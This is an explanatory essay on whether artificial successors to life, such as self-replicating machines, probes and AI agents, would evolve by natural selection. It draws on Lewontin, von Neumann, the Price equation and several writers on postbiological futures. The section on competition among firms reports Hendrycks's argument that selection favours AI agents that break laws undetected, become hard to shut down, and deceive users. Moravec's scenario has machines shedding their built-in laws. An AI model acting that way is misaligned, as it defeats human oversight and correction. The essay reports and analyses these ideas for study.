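# Would artificial successors to life still evolve? Natural selection, diversity and the spread of self-copying machines

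## What natural selection requires, and what could replace life

Successor technology means machines or software that could persist and make more of themselves after biological life, or without it. No such technology runs without people today, but biologists, philosophers and computer scientists have long argued about how it would develop. Natural selection has shaped every living thing on Earth, and it might also shape whatever replaced life, with machines varying, competing, splitting into kinds and spreading. Alternatively, deliberate design might end this process.

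Suppose a machine lands on an asteroid, mines metal and minerals, and builds a copy of itself. The two build two more, and so on. Eventually a copying error gives one machine a drill that wears out more slowly. That machine makes more copies before it breaks down, and its copies have the same drill. After enough rounds of copying, most of the machines on the asteroid have this drill, though nobody chose it. This would be natural selection. It would not happen if the first machine's designers made copying so exact that no drill ever differed from the plan, if the machines calculated the best drill and all switched to it in the same week, or if an owner on Earth inspected each new machine and scrapped any that differed.

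Most writing about successors to life concerns software agents, self-building robots or space probes. Software agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on their own, are the closest to existing technology. They can be copied quickly, but something else has to supply the computers and electricity. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models such agents as AI systems that write their own successors, while people decide how much computing power each program's descendants receive. Self-building robots would have to mine materials, supply power and assemble new robots. No single robot would need to do all of this, because a mixed group of machines could reproduce collectively, with the work divided as in an ant colony. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) traces this idea to a novel of 1872. A self-replicating probe, or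 von Neumann probe, would be a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from local material and sends them on.

### Three conditions, none of them biological

The drill spreads because three things are true on the asteroid. The best-known statement of them comes from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*. In plain words:

1. Variation: the members of a population differ in form, workings or behaviour.
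2. Heredity: offspring resemble their parents in the features that differ.
3. Differences in reproduction: the different kinds survive and multiply at different rates.

Biologists call the third a difference in fitness, where fitness means the average number of copies a variant leaves per generation. A machine that copies itself quickly has high fitness even if it does nothing else useful.

Lewontin's list doesn't mention genes. He specified no mechanism of inheritance and noted that cultural transmission would serve as well as the Mendelian kind. He also didn't require resources to be scarce. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use are under selection if one divides faster, because its share of the total rises. He concluded that any entities with variation, reproduction and heredity may evolve, and he could point to an example much simpler than a living organism.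 Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues had mixed the four building blocks of RNA with a copying enzyme and added a single RNA molecule as a template. Copying errors produced mutants, some of which were copied faster. In the presence of a chemical that hinders copying, the original molecule doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes. At those rates, the mutant would increase relative to the original by a factor of about 42,000 in an hour. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute, so the mutant had no advantage. Selection occurred even though the experimenters supplied the enzyme and the ingredients, much as people now supply the computers on which software runs.

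In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007) looked for counterexamples to this list and its later versions. Some of what he found matters for machines. The 1970 wording required fitness itself to be heritable, which is too strict. If height is heritable and tall individuals leave more offspring in one generation, average height rises even if height has no effect on the number of offspring in the next. He also objected to basing the theory on "replicators", a term popularized by the biologist Richard Dawkins, when the term implies a fixed standard of copying accuracy. Offspring need only resemble their parents more than they resemble randomly chosen members of the parents' generation. In what follows, a replicator is therefore anything that leaves copies, whoever or whatever makes them, and whose features affect how many it leaves.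 A lineage is a replicator together with all its descendants.

Populations can change without selection. If the asteroid holds ten machines, five of each of two types that copy equally well, and a meteorite destroys one, the shares move from 50–50 to 44–56 for reasons unrelated to how either type works. This kind of chance change is called drift, and it matters most in small populations. For example, a meteorite may destroy the first machine with the better drill while it is still the only one, and the population then loses that drill.

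Design can change a population without selection. An engineer who sends a new drill plan to every machine at once changes the whole population, though no type has outbred another. But design and selection can be combined. If the engineer tries forty drills and keeps making the one that lasts longest, that is breeder selection, or domestication, in which someone decides which variants to copy, as a farmer does with cattle. Selection is feral when no one chooses and the variants that persist are those that get themselves copied. Godfrey-Smith treats the line between natural and artificial selection as unimportant for biological theory, and he denies that variation has to be random. Selection can act on variants that someone produced on purpose, although it may then explain less of the result. This weakens the claim that intelligent design abolishes selection by definition. Designed machines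 would escape selection only if they stopped differing, if their copies stopped inheriting the differences, or if the differences stopped affecting the number of copies, and whether any of these would happen is an empirical question.

### How a machine could pass on a change

Of the three conditions, heredity looks hardest for a machine to meet. A machine seems to need a complete plan of itself to build its own duplicate. Because the plan is part of the machine, it would have to contain a plan of the plan, and so on without end. The mathematician John von Neumann found a way around this problem in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* (1948), five years before Watson and Crick published the structure of DNA.

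Von Neumann imagined a machine floating in a reservoir among loose parts of about a dozen kinds. It has three working units and a stored description, which one can picture as a punched tape. Unit A, the constructor, reads a description and assembles whatever it describes. Unit B, the copier, duplicates a description without interpreting it. Unit C, the controller, has A build the described machine and B copy the description, then inserts the copy into the new machine and releases it. If the tape describes A, B and C together, the product is another A, B and C with its own copy of the tape, ready to repeat the process. The tape describes only the working units, not itself, which avoids an endless regress of descriptions within descriptions. The machine uses the tape twice, first as instructions and then as an object to copy. Von Neumann remarked that the description functions roughly as a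 gene does.

In lectures at Illinois the following year, von Neumann added a fourth unit, D, for any further device the machine builds along with itself. He reasoned that a random change to one element of A, B or C usually stops the machine from reproducing fully. A change to the description doesn't affect the machine that carries it but shows up in the offspring. If the altered passage describes A, B or C, the offspring will probably be sterile. If it describes D, the offspring has a modified device, D′, but otherwise works as before and passes on the modified description. On the asteroid, D would be the drill, and since a drill affects how fast a machine can build, all three of Lewontin's conditions would then hold.

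Von Neumann wanted to exclude growing crystals, which reproduce in a naive sense, so he required that a self-reproducing thing be able to mutate and pass on its mutations. He also observed that ordinary machine tools make things simpler than themselves, while living things have had descendants more elaborate than their ancestors. He inferred that a machine needs some minimum number of parts to build its equal or something more complex, and that with fewer parts it can build only simpler machines. He guessed that the minimum was in the millions, but admitted he had no good estimate.

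This shows that heredity in machines is logically possible, but not that a self-copying factory would work on an asteroid. The scheme assumed a reservoir of ready-made parts. Taylor and Dorin point out in the book chapter *From Idea to Reality* that it also left out fuel and energy and had no means of repair, so any outside damage could disable the machine for good. Von Neumann worked out a detailed version on a grid of squares, where one machine and its tape filled about 200,000 squares. No one ran even a simplified form of it on a computer until 1995.

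The same chapter describes an early example of how little the three conditions can produce on their own. In the early 1950s the mathematician Nils Barricelli devised a strip of squares in which whole numbers copied themselves into other squares and mutated when two of them collided. The numbers adapted to their surroundings and then settled into a stable state. Barricelli complained that however many mutations occurred, they would "never become anything more complex than plain numbers". He got parasites, self-repair and successions of dominant types only after he changed the rules so that numbers could reproduce only with the help of other numbers. Lewontin's conditions are therefore enough to make a population change, but rich behaviour of this kind requires something more.

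### Counting the change

How much change to expect is a matter of arithmetic, and the general formula is due to George Price, who worked on evolutionary theory in London around 1970. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, describes it as the mathematical foundation of several topics in evolutionary biology, with uses in many other sciences. Let z be a number that records some feature of each replicator, and w the number of copies that the replicator leaves. Let d be the average z of those copies minus the z of the parent. Write Z and W for the averages of z and w over the whole population. Then, from one generation to the next,

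change in Z = Cov(w, z)/W + E(w × d)/W

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when replicators with a higher z tend to leave more copies, and E is the average over the population. The first term is selection, which changes the average z because replicators with more of the feature leave more or fewer copies. The second term covers all changes in transmission that make copies differ from their parents, including copying errors and deliberate redesign.

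In a population where half the machines leave 2.0 copies each and half leave 2.2, the average number of copies is 2.1. If z is 1 for the second type and 0 for the first, Z is the second type's share. The covariance is the average of w times z, which is 1.1, minus 2.1 × 0.5, or 0.05. Dividing this by 2.1 gives 0.024, so the second type rises from 50% to 52.4% in one generation. An observer might well miss that change, but the ratio between the types grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation. After 50 generations it is about 117 to 1, which gives the second type a share of about 99%. The result is the same even if most of the machines are lost for lack of ore, provided both types are lost in equal proportion, because the calculation uses only shares.

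If the copies do not inherit the difference, each new machine has an even chance of being either type, whatever its parent. The first term is still +0.024, but the second is now −0.024, because copies of the better type are on average worse than their parents and copies of the other type are on average better. The sum is zero, and it will still be zero after 50 generations, however large the advantage, because no machine inherits it.

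In intermediate cases, inheritance is real but biased. Godfrey-Smith gives an example, adapted from the philosopher Robert Brandon, with twelve individuals in three grades of wealth. The two who reproduce most are rich, the two who leave no offspring are poor, and wealth is strongly heritable. Yet the next generation has exactly the same make-up as the last, because some offspring are a grade poorer than their parents. The two terms, +0.11 and −0.11, cancel out. Similarly, a colony of machines whose worn tools made slightly inferior copies could stay the same across generations despite ongoing selection.

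Counting copies per generation can also mislead when generations differ in length. Suppose two types of machine each leave two copies and then stop working, but one type takes a year to do this and the other takes two. They have the same fitness by the definition above, but starting from one machine of each type, after ten years there are 1,024 of the fast type and 32 of the slow. Because the speed of copying matters as well as the number of copies, Godfrey-Smith regards the usual short statements of natural selection as idealisations that suit annual plants better than most organisms.

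If the feature z is fitness itself and copies are perfect, the second term disappears and the first becomes the variance of fitness divided by mean fitness. This is never negative, so average fitness cannot fall. The statistician Ronald Fisher published a version of this result in 1930 as the fundamental theorem of natural selection. In the example, the average rises from 2.1 copies to about 2.105. Harris stresses that the guarantee is narrow. It fails when there is appreciable mutation, since most mutations in living things lower fitness, and machines that redesign their offspring are even further from perfect copying. The Price equation itself holds for any population, evolving or not, because it is an identity. It splits a change into two parts after the fact, but it doesn't explain why one machine leaves more copies than another or predict whether that machine will keep doing so when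 the ore runs out.

### An old question and four answers

The idea of evolving machines is almost as old as the theory of natural selection. On 13 June 1863, less than four years after *The Origin of Species* appeared, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by Samuel Butler signed "Cellarius". Butler wrote that "we are ourselves creating our own successors" and recommended, perhaps not quite seriously, that people destroy every machine at once. He saw that people were selecting machines for their usefulness, as breeders select animals. He also saw that this might change if machines gained reproductive organs of their own and no longer depended on people to produce their young, and he thought people had every interest in giving them such organs. Taylor and Dorin describe how his views later changed. In 1865 he treated machines as extensions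 of the human body, and in the novel *Erewhon* (1872) as something closer to parasites, which improve because the market rewards people for making them "breed better and better". The idea that machines could evolve without people selecting them appeared at almost the same time. Around 1867 Alfred Marshall, later a famous economist, told a Cambridge discussion club about a machine that makes others like itself. Its descendants would vary slightly by accident, those best suited to their surroundings would find fuel most easily and keep going longest, and natural selection would be in full operation.

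Present-day writers fall into four camps. Some hold that selection is unavoidable, because any population of things that copy themselves with heritable differences will eventually consist mostly of the variants that copy best, whatever their makers intended. Others expect design to replace selection, since machines that can copy themselves exactly and use foresight to improve themselves don't need blind trial and error. A third camp thinks breeders will keep control by choosing which machines multiply, so that machines evolve as wheat and cattle have. The fourth thinks coordination could stop selection altogether, through binding agreements or through what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top that can prevent threats to its own supremacy.

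## The case that artificial successors would evolve and diversify

In *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox*, an essay on the internet forum LessWrong, Craig Walton tries to show that machines would evolve even if they copied themselves perfectly. This would be more convincing than the usual argument that no copying process is perfect, because better methods might make errors too rare to matter. Walton, an Earth scientist who studies the origins of life at ETH Zurich and Cambridge, warns that his knowledge of AI is shallow. He was answering the astrophysicists Martin Rees and Mario Livio, who suggested in 2024 that whatever follows humanity will develop without natural selection and need not expand.

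### A family tree with one root

Walton grants his opponents a machine that makes no copying errors and tries to keep the same information and goals wherever it goes. His argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. To copy itself at a new star, the machine has to use the energy and materials it finds there, which vary from place to place.
2. Once it adjusts to local conditions, it no longer holds quite the same information as its relatives elsewhere.
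3. The relatives could compare notes and bring themselves back into line, but no message travels faster than light, so this takes longer the further apart they are.
4. Distant branches therefore grow apart, and they keep splitting as they spread.

The result is a family tree of machines across the galaxy. Walton calls its root the Last Universal Common AI, after the last universal common ancestor of everything now alive on Earth. He uses "AI" for anything from a simple self-copying device to a sentient being. A machine could stay the same by not interacting with its surroundings, but then it could not build copies, so he concludes that only a machine that never expands can escape evolution. He accepts that machines aware of evolution might try to limit or steer their own diversification, but doubts that they would succeed over the largest distances and longest times.

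The delay could give selection time to change a distant population. In a galaxy 100,000 light-years wide, about the width of ours, a message from one edge to the other and its reply take 200,000 years in total, or 200 generations if each generation of machines lasts 1,000 years. Suppose that when the message is sent, one machine in a million at the sender's edge has a heritable change that lets it leave 10% more copies than the others. After 200 generations, its descendants outnumber the other machines there by about 190 to 1, so the reply reaches a very different population from the one that sent the message. With an advantage of 1%, though, only about seven machines in a million would have the change by then.

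Over shorter distances the delay matters much less. Two machines less than 500 light-years apart can exchange a message and a reply within one 1,000-year generation, so a fairly large region could stay coordinated. Messages would also travel faster than the machines. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) gives 650,000 years as the minimum time for probes moving at a tenth of the speed of light to spread through the galaxy. Such a probe needs 1,000 years to reach a star 100 light-years away, and a message sent 800 years after its departure would still get there first. The speed of light therefore slows correction but does not prevent it, and machines that all set out with the same goals might need little correction.

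### Different machines, same description

Walton moves too quickly from the claim that machines would adjust to local conditions to the claim that they would evolve. Von Neumann's self-copying machine builds its offspring from a stored tape, which might specify a steel frame where there is iron and an aluminium frame where there is none. Machines at two different stars would then look different but carry identical tapes, and a copy sent from one star to the other would build whichever frame suited its new home. Offspring would resemble their parents in this respect only because they lived in the same place. The variation would not be heritable, so selection could not build on it. In the discussion below Raiden's *AI as a resolution to the Fermi Paradox* (2016), a commenter called turchin assumed that an AI could make self-replicating probes that do not evolve, and a tape like this is part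 of what such probes would need.

However, a tape can only cover conditions its author foresaw. If a machine meets something unexpected, works out a solution and adds it to its tape, its copies inherit the solution but its distant relatives don't. Walton's argument works for adjustments of this kind, so its strength depends largely on how often machines would meet conditions their tapes don't cover.

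The roboticist Hans Moravec thought artificial successors would be surprised all the time. In *The Age of Robots* (1993), he imagined fully automated companies that compete for human customers and put their research divisions on asteroids, where a small "seed" colony can grow by processing local material. Laws built into the machines keep them obedient. Then some of the parent companies fail. Their surviving divisions pay no taxes and answer to no voters, so they begin to alter themselves, and the old laws gradually matter less. In a Wired profile that Elon University has put online, Moravec calls the result "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". People who give up their human bodies and legal rights to live as machines in space join these divisions, and he calls both groups "Exes".

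Exes can do things that no animal lineage can, such as switching to an iron skeleton in one step. Moravec still wrote that "Darwinian selection will remain the final arbiter", because foresight is poor, particularly when a mind tries to predict something more complex than itself, and prototypes reveal only short-term problems. Exes that make one big mistake or too many small ones perish, and the lucky few that choose mostly right become the ancestors of later generations.

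He also suggested that the Exes would inherit a "constitution" of general principles. Each Ex constantly revises its detailed design but hardly ever touches its constitution, because it cannot predict what would happen if it changed its basic habits of behaviour. Once in a while an accident or a long study changes a constitution slightly, or one Ex adopts part of another's, and the versions that work better slowly become more common. The constitution passes from one generation to the next wherever the machine lives, so it provides the heredity that the two frames lacked.

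Moravec expected Exes to continue mainly by rebuilding themselves and only secondarily by reproducing, but if selection works through survival alone, the population eventually dies out. If there were a thousand Exes, a tenth of them perished each century and nothing replaced them, only one would be left after about 66 centuries. Moravec's Exes do sometimes divide or found colonies, so their numbers could recover, but their constitutions could evolve no faster than this reproduction allowed. Some of his forecasts were wrong, such as a first generation of general-purpose robots between 2000 and 2010 that would eventually be cheap enough for some households, but his point about foresight doesn't depend on those dates.

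### Designed diversity

Machines with much better foresight would probably still come in many kinds. The Cambridge zoologist Arik Kershenbaum argues this in *The Zoologist's Guide to the Galaxy* (2021), in a passage that Nautilus printed as *How Intelligent Could Life Be Without Natural Selection?* He begins with *Crabs on the Island*, a Soviet science fiction story by Anatoly Dneprov. In it, two engineers release a self-copying robot on a desert island. Its descendants start to vary, and eventually the larger ones break up the smaller ones for parts. Kershenbaum then asks what would happen if the robots could plan.

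In Kershenbaum's example, an intelligent probe lands on a planet and starts building daughter machines. It tries to prevent mutations, since random variation is useful only in a process without foresight. But it needs one daughter that swims and another that flies. The swimmer builds one machine for deep water and one for shallow water, and the process continues as the planet changes. Eventually machines fill a great many niches, each designed for its own and none with useless leftover parts like human wisdom teeth. Kershenbaum says that this diversity would not arise by the mechanisms familiar on Earth. If he is right, finding many kinds of machine would not show that natural selection had produced them.

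Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, gives a reason for a machine to vary its offspring even when they all live in the same place. If they are clones, they all share any weakness that a competitor finds in one of them. An agent surrounded by rivals may therefore do better to make similar machines than identical ones, just as farmers plant several varieties so that one disease cannot destroy the whole crop. Even a machine that could copy itself perfectly, as Walton grants his opponents, might then have good reason to vary its copies.

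Kershenbaum thinks that much else from biology, including conflict, trade-offs, mutation and even death, would persist among machines that had otherwise bypassed natural selection. Machines cannot improve without changing, and any change risks introducing errors. They also cannot rule out exploitation. He cites Nick Bostrom's suggestion that artificial intelligences which share information efficiently would have no use for antlers, peacock feathers or birdsong, because they could send the same message by something like email. Kershenbaum is not convinced that such a community would stay so orderly. Its members would be competing with others as clever as themselves, and some would cheat if they benefited from it.

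He may be conceding more than he needs to. Suppose a machine gains material by cheating its neighbours and so builds more copies of itself, which also cheat. This meets Lewontin's three conditions, even if a very intelligent designer invented the cheating. Cheating would spread without selection only if other machines saw that it was useful and adopted it. Both could happen at once, and an observer who saw only that cheating had become common could not tell which had contributed more.

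### When a difference affects copying

Heritable differences lead to natural selection only if they affect how successfully the machines copy themselves. If each act of copying left one harmless change somewhere in a long description, two lineages that had been separated for 200 generations would differ in about 400 places, but neither would copy itself any faster than before. This divergence would be drift, which could produce a branching family tree of machines across the galaxy without any selection.

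Hendrycks's appendix gives a stricter version of Lewontin's conditions, taken from Godfrey-Smith, which adds that individuals with a feature must leave more descendants partly because of that feature. If one branch of machines happened to settle among metal-rich stars and left more copies than other branches as a result, its type of antenna could become the most common in the galaxy without having helped the branch spread. The stricter version would not count this as selection for the antenna. To detect selection, one would have to compare machines that have different antennas but live in the same surroundings.

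Walton lists non-random selection among the requirements for Darwinian evolution, but his argument from the speed of light supports only divergence. The claim that machines spread over great distances would diverge looks sound, provided they meet conditions their makers didn't foresee and pass on what they learn. Selection is also probable, though it doesn't follow from divergence. Machines that work out and pass on their own ways of mining, storing power and assembling parts would be changing the processes that determine how fast they can build copies, and it would be surprising if none of the changes affected that speed. Selection would act first among neighbours using the same ore, because machines at opposite ends of the galaxy have nothing to compete for.

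### Competition among firms and armies

Hendrycks, who works at the Center for AI Safety, argues that AI systems already differ in how often they are copied. Companies, governments and militaries adapt AI agents to their own purposes, so the agents vary. Developers start from earlier versions or imitate a rival's, so later agents resemble earlier ones. Hendrycks counts even a system trained from scratch as an heir to earlier ones, since its developers reuse successful architectures, data and training environments. People also use and imitate some agents more than others.

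His main illustration is the web browser. Microsoft prevented people from removing Internet Explorer, but they stopped using it as it became slow and incompatible with newer websites, and Microsoft issued the final version in 2022. Internet Explorer's replacement, Edge, uses the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome. Chrome's design has thus spread to its main rival's products, although browsers do not copy themselves.

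So far this is hard to dispute, partly because Lewontin's conditions are so easy to meet. Hendrycks goes further and argues that competition will favour selfish agents. Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options and will outperform the first whenever it can gain by breaking the law unnoticed. Competitors then copy it. Or suppose one system is easy to switch off, while another is so entangled in a firm's daily operations that switching it off would be expensive. The entangled system is more likely to be running in ten years. Neither case requires the system to want anything. Hendrycks compares them with male lions, which often kill cubs fathered by other males because the mother can then mate again sooner. A gene for kindness to all cubs would not last long, whatever the lions intend.

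He also considers whether evolution might make AI systems kind, since it has produced vampire bats that feed hungry members of their group and ants that work for a queen. He thinks these examples give people little reason to expect kindness from AI. Returning favours makes sense only while the other side has something to offer, and people might soon have nothing that a far more capable machine needs. If AI systems evolved to help their relatives, they would help one another rather than people, because they have more information in common with each other than with us.

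One objection is that people choose which systems to build and buy, which makes this breeder selection. Hendrycks replies that the choice is often not free. Managers choose what keeps them competitive, because if they prefer a safer but less effective system, they may lose business to those who don't. He concludes that natural selection fairly describes nearly all industrial AI development. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich disagree and think it more closely resembles the domestication of animals.

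Part of the difficulty is that Hendrycks uses "selfish" for behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others. On this definition an AI that takes over someone's job is often behaving selfishly, and so is a bee that dies defending a hive full of its relatives. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, applies the word to AIs that help people develop more intelligent but less interpretable successors. If selfishness covers nearly everything that helps information spread, saying that selection favours it adds little. Deception and the pursuit of power are what should worry people, and the claim that selection favours those needs separate evidence. Hendrycks says that seeking power can sometimes reduce an agent's fitness. Deception helps an agent spread only as long as its users don't find out, so whether selection favours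 it depends on how well they can check and what happens to the agents they catch.

Hendrycks thinks selection is assured once the basic conditions hold, but that its strength is an open question. It depends on how fast AI systems adapt, how many different ones there are and how fiercely their owners compete. He doesn't regard selection as inescapable, because unprecedented coordination between companies and between nations could remove the competition. His strongest point may be the speed of AI generations. A human generation takes decades, but he imagines several generations of AI passing in minutes, which would leave anyone very little time to intervene.

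### Why evolved machines might stay at home

Walton's tree also requires the machines to travel. A reader of his essay questioned whether they would, arguing that evolved beings do not calculate how to leave the most descendants but repeat whatever was adaptive in the past, and that flying to the stars has never been adaptive for anything. Walton answered that things which evolve must replicate, so expansion is necessary by definition, and that something adapted to living in space would face no real barrier to colonising it.

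The first part of this answer is mistaken, because a population can replicate forever without growing if each machine leaves an average of one working successor before it wears out. Selection continues in such a population because some machines leave two successors and others leave none.

In the same discussion, a commenter said that organisms generally move towards useful resources in places much like the ones they came from. Settlers with this habit would do well on a planet with breathable air and good soil, but real planets are nothing like that, and a small hole or a missing mineral could kill them. Walton replied that this is a problem for organic life and that machines already operate throughout the solar system and beyond. The commenter agreed but added that cosmic radiation damages machines too, though shielding, self-checking and spare parts might deal with it.

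This shows that machines can survive in space, but the ones there now went because people sent them. Selection can strengthen a tendency to travel only if some machines already have it and leave more copies as a result. Designers could supply the tendency, as they would in a self-replicating probe. It might also develop from an older behavior, if some machines that move to the next asteroid when the ore runs out gradually come to make longer trips. But crossing several light-years to an unfamiliar star is very different from moving to another asteroid, and there are few useful destinations at most of the distances in between.

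Selection might even favour staying put. Moravec expected some Exes to push on to nearby stars while others defended territory around the sun. He predicted in *Pigs in Cyberspace* that as the undeveloped frontier became a smaller fraction of what the machines held, success would depend increasingly on using the matter they already had in finer ways. A lineage that learned to do twice as much with one asteroid might not need a second. Walton goes on to argue from the lack of any sign of aliens that intelligence is rare, but his argument requires machines that leave home, which evolution alone does not guarantee.

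## The case that designed machines would leave natural selection behind

Walton was answering *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*, a Scientific American article by Mario Livio and Martin Rees, who was then Britain's Astronomer Royal. It appeared in June 2023, not 2024. Its author note mentions a book from September 2024, but an AIPressRoom commentary on Rees's BBC essay *If alien life is artificially intelligent* (2023) already says the article came out in June.

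Rees and Livio expect machines to overtake people, possibly within one or two centuries, because chemistry and metabolism limit the size and processing power of organic brains but not of computers. The machines could last for billions of years, perhaps in deep space, and keep changing faster than living things do. Natural selection favored the fittest, but posthuman evolution "will not involve natural selection", they write, and so "need not be aggressive or expansionist at all". They suggest that our electronic descendants might lead quiet, contemplative lives for a billion years.

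"Need not" is a modest claim, since it would be true if even one kind of long-lived machine could be peaceful. The claim that designed machines would leave natural selection behind is much stronger, and Rees and Livio give no argument for it. They also conclude that people won't be able to understand such machines' motives, which makes it hard to predict that the machines would be quiet.

Rees had been developing these ideas for years. He described the limits of "wet" brains in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015). By 2018 he was calling the next stage of evolution "secular intelligent design", meaning design by people or machines rather than a god, in an interview quoted in Mind Matters' *Noted Astronomer Envisions Cyborgs on Mars* (2018). He told the Academy of Achievement that life beyond Earth would evolve through "intelligent design by the creatures themselves".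 In *Why First Contact Could Be With Artificial Life*, an undated editorial for the SETI League, he wrote that evolution by secular intelligent design "need not be aggressive or expansionist", almost the same words as in his article with Livio. He was more cautious in a piece for The Conversation, which Mind Matters was quoting by November 2021, writing that artificial aliens might be peaceful and inquisitive but could also be expansionist, as most people who have thought about the matter seem to expect.

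The older phrase is easier to defend than the later denial of natural selection, because selection can act on designed variants too.

### How quiet machines could acquire a drive to spread

The argument is that designed minds would lack the drives that natural selection gave animals, and that no later selection would give them those drives.

It is plausible that machines built from scratch would start without the drives that animals evolved. Animals compete for food and territory because ancestors that did so left more descendants. A machine built to do mathematics has no such ancestors and no obvious reason to want territory for its own sake. The claim is less plausible for machines that begin as copies of human minds, which might keep human ambitions.

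Even if every machine starts out content, later selection could still change the population. Suppose a large colony of quiet machines lives around one star, and each builds one replacement before it wears out after 1,000 years. One machine in a million then has a small, heritable redesign that raises its average to 1.001 replacements. If accidents don't eliminate the first few carriers, the new type will be as common as the old after about 13,800 generations, or 14 million years. That is less than 2% of the billion years that Rees and Livio have in mind. The machines don't need to want more descendants for this to happen. A variant that took energy from its neighbours to build extra replacements could spread in the same way, and much faster if it gained a larger advantage.

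This outcome isn't certain. The machines might correct every difference between them, or agree on how many replacements each may build. Rees also suggested in The Conversation that extraterrestrials could be a single integrated intelligence. If such a mind repaired itself without making independent copies, there would be no rival lineages for selection to act on. But something has to prevent selection for as long as the machines last, and being designed isn't enough to do that.

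In *Theories Of Unnatural Selection*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson predicts "vast and rapid competition and selection" even after biology as we know it has ended, and he asks biologists to help work out how it would go. That is harder to work out if distant machines would diverge, as Walton argues, because a rule that every machine shares at the start may not stay the same everywhere.

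### Intelligence as the driving force

Some writers on postbiological civilizations, in which the main intelligences are no longer living organisms, have proposed a replacement for natural selection. In *Bringing Culture to Cosmos* (2003), the historian of science Steven Dick argues that cultural evolution takes over. By this he means change in knowledge, technology and institutions, which is already much faster than biological change. His central claim, which he calls the Intelligence Principle, is that maintaining, improving and perpetuating knowledge and intelligence drives cultural evolution, and that intelligence will be improved wherever it can be.

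Dick applies this principle to astronomical time. He reckons that the oldest Sun-like stars formed about 12.5 billion years ago. If intelligence takes about five billion years to appear, roughly as it did on Earth, the first intelligent beings could have appeared 7.5 billion years ago. He expects a civilization with electronic computers to stay biological for less than a few hundred years, pass through a period of human–machine hybrids, and almost certainly be postbiological after 1,000 years. He compares a biological phase of about a thousand years with a machine phase of about a billion and concludes that only one civilization in a million is biological.

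That ratio depends almost entirely on how long machines last. If they typically survived for 9,000 years after a biological phase of 1,000 years, one civilization in ten would be biological. Dick admits that our only example of a technological civilization is our own, which shows only that one can last at least 100 years. He also concedes that predictions of a machine takeover may underestimate moral and ethical resistance, though he expects this resistance to weaken over the long term.

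His reason for expecting intelligence to increase is partly Darwinian. He writes that societies seek knowledge to gain an advantage, and that a society endangers itself if it passes up a chance to become more intelligent. He compares this with how *Homo sapiens* outcompeted other hominids, and says that knowledge has "selective advantage". If competition between societies pushes them towards machine intelligence, the machines would remain subject to that competition until something ended it.

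Dick's self-reproducing machines would also have very good heredity, because they could pass everything they had learned to their offspring, whereas a child has to learn most things again. He thinks that some machines might come to have darker purposes, either programmed by their makers or evolved. His postbiological universe may therefore still involve selection.

### Small, cold and efficient

Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, and Robert Bradbury built on Dick's principle in 2005. Ćirković and Bradbury, in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, assume that advanced civilizations care above all about processing information, and ask where they could do it best. (SETI is the search for extraterrestrial intelligence.) Physics sets a limit on how much information an ordinary computer can process with a given amount of energy:

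maximum bits = E/(k × T × ln 2)

Here E is the energy, T is the computer's temperature above absolute zero, k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy, and ln 2 is about 0.69. Halving the temperature doubles the maximum number of bits. At 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, the temperature of the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang, the maximum number is about 110 times as high as at room temperature.

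Using a refrigerator to get this gain would take energy that counts against the total, so it is better to move somewhere cold. Starlight warms solid objects less towards the edge of the galaxy, and Ćirković and Bradbury calculate that in its outermost regions efficiency rises with the square root of the distance from the centre. A computer four times as far out could do twice as much computing with the same energy. But matter also becomes scarcer, so at some point moving further stops being worthwhile. They imagine civilizations making the journey slowly, as stored information, and using almost no energy except to speed up and slow down.

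These civilizations would resemble city-states more than colonial empires. Their parts would need to stay close together, because a mind split between two stars would wait years for one half to reply to the other. Centauri Dreams' *Computation Between the Stars* (2018) discusses the physicist Frank Wilczek's similar idea that a civilization based on computation gains most by becoming small, fast and closely integrated. Rees has suggested that artificial minds might even hibernate for billions of years until the universe is cooler, in which case living quietly could be a practical choice.

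The case for efficiency is good, but efficiency does not replace resources. A civilization that does 110 times as much with each unit of energy can still double what it does by doubling its energy supply. Once it nears the physical limit on efficiency, acquiring more energy is the main way left to grow. Ćirković and Bradbury call their assumption that civilizations will seek efficiency the "most controversial" part of their argument. They defend it by arguing that a civilization would want as much computing capacity and efficiency as possible, whether it cared most about pleasure or achievement. But a desire for capacity could just as easily lead to expansion.

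In *Against the Empire*, Ćirković (2008) replies that a civilization need not run out of energy at home when its star fades. Nuclear fusion turns less than 1% of a star's mass into usable energy, and the gravitational field of the burnt-out remnant holds at least ten times as much. Travelling to other stars will probably always take a lot of resources, and fighting over occupied ones would take far more. He also argues that city-states have been more common than empires in history, though he admits this is his weakest argument.

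Beings could still want to expand even if expansion took many resources, so Ćirković's argument about motives matters more. He argues that life fills every available niche because of natural selection, and that it is inconsistent to explain human ambition by evolution and then expect the same ambition in beings that no longer evolve that way. His example is the uploaded minds in Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, who face no competition, threatening environment or pressure on resources.

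But in the same passage he says these minds can copy themselves easily and are "expanding freely" through the galaxy. If some of them liked copying themselves more than others did, and their copies inherited that preference, minds with the preference would become a larger share of the population. This would not require a hostile environment or scarce resources.

Ćirković mentions Lamarckian inheritance, in which offspring receive what their parents acquired or learned, as an alternative mechanism that might dominate. He and Bradbury had predicted a similar shift, to intentional and "quasi-Lamarckian" evolution. Useful changes would then appear more quickly and machines could pass them on directly, but some lineages could still leave more copies than others.

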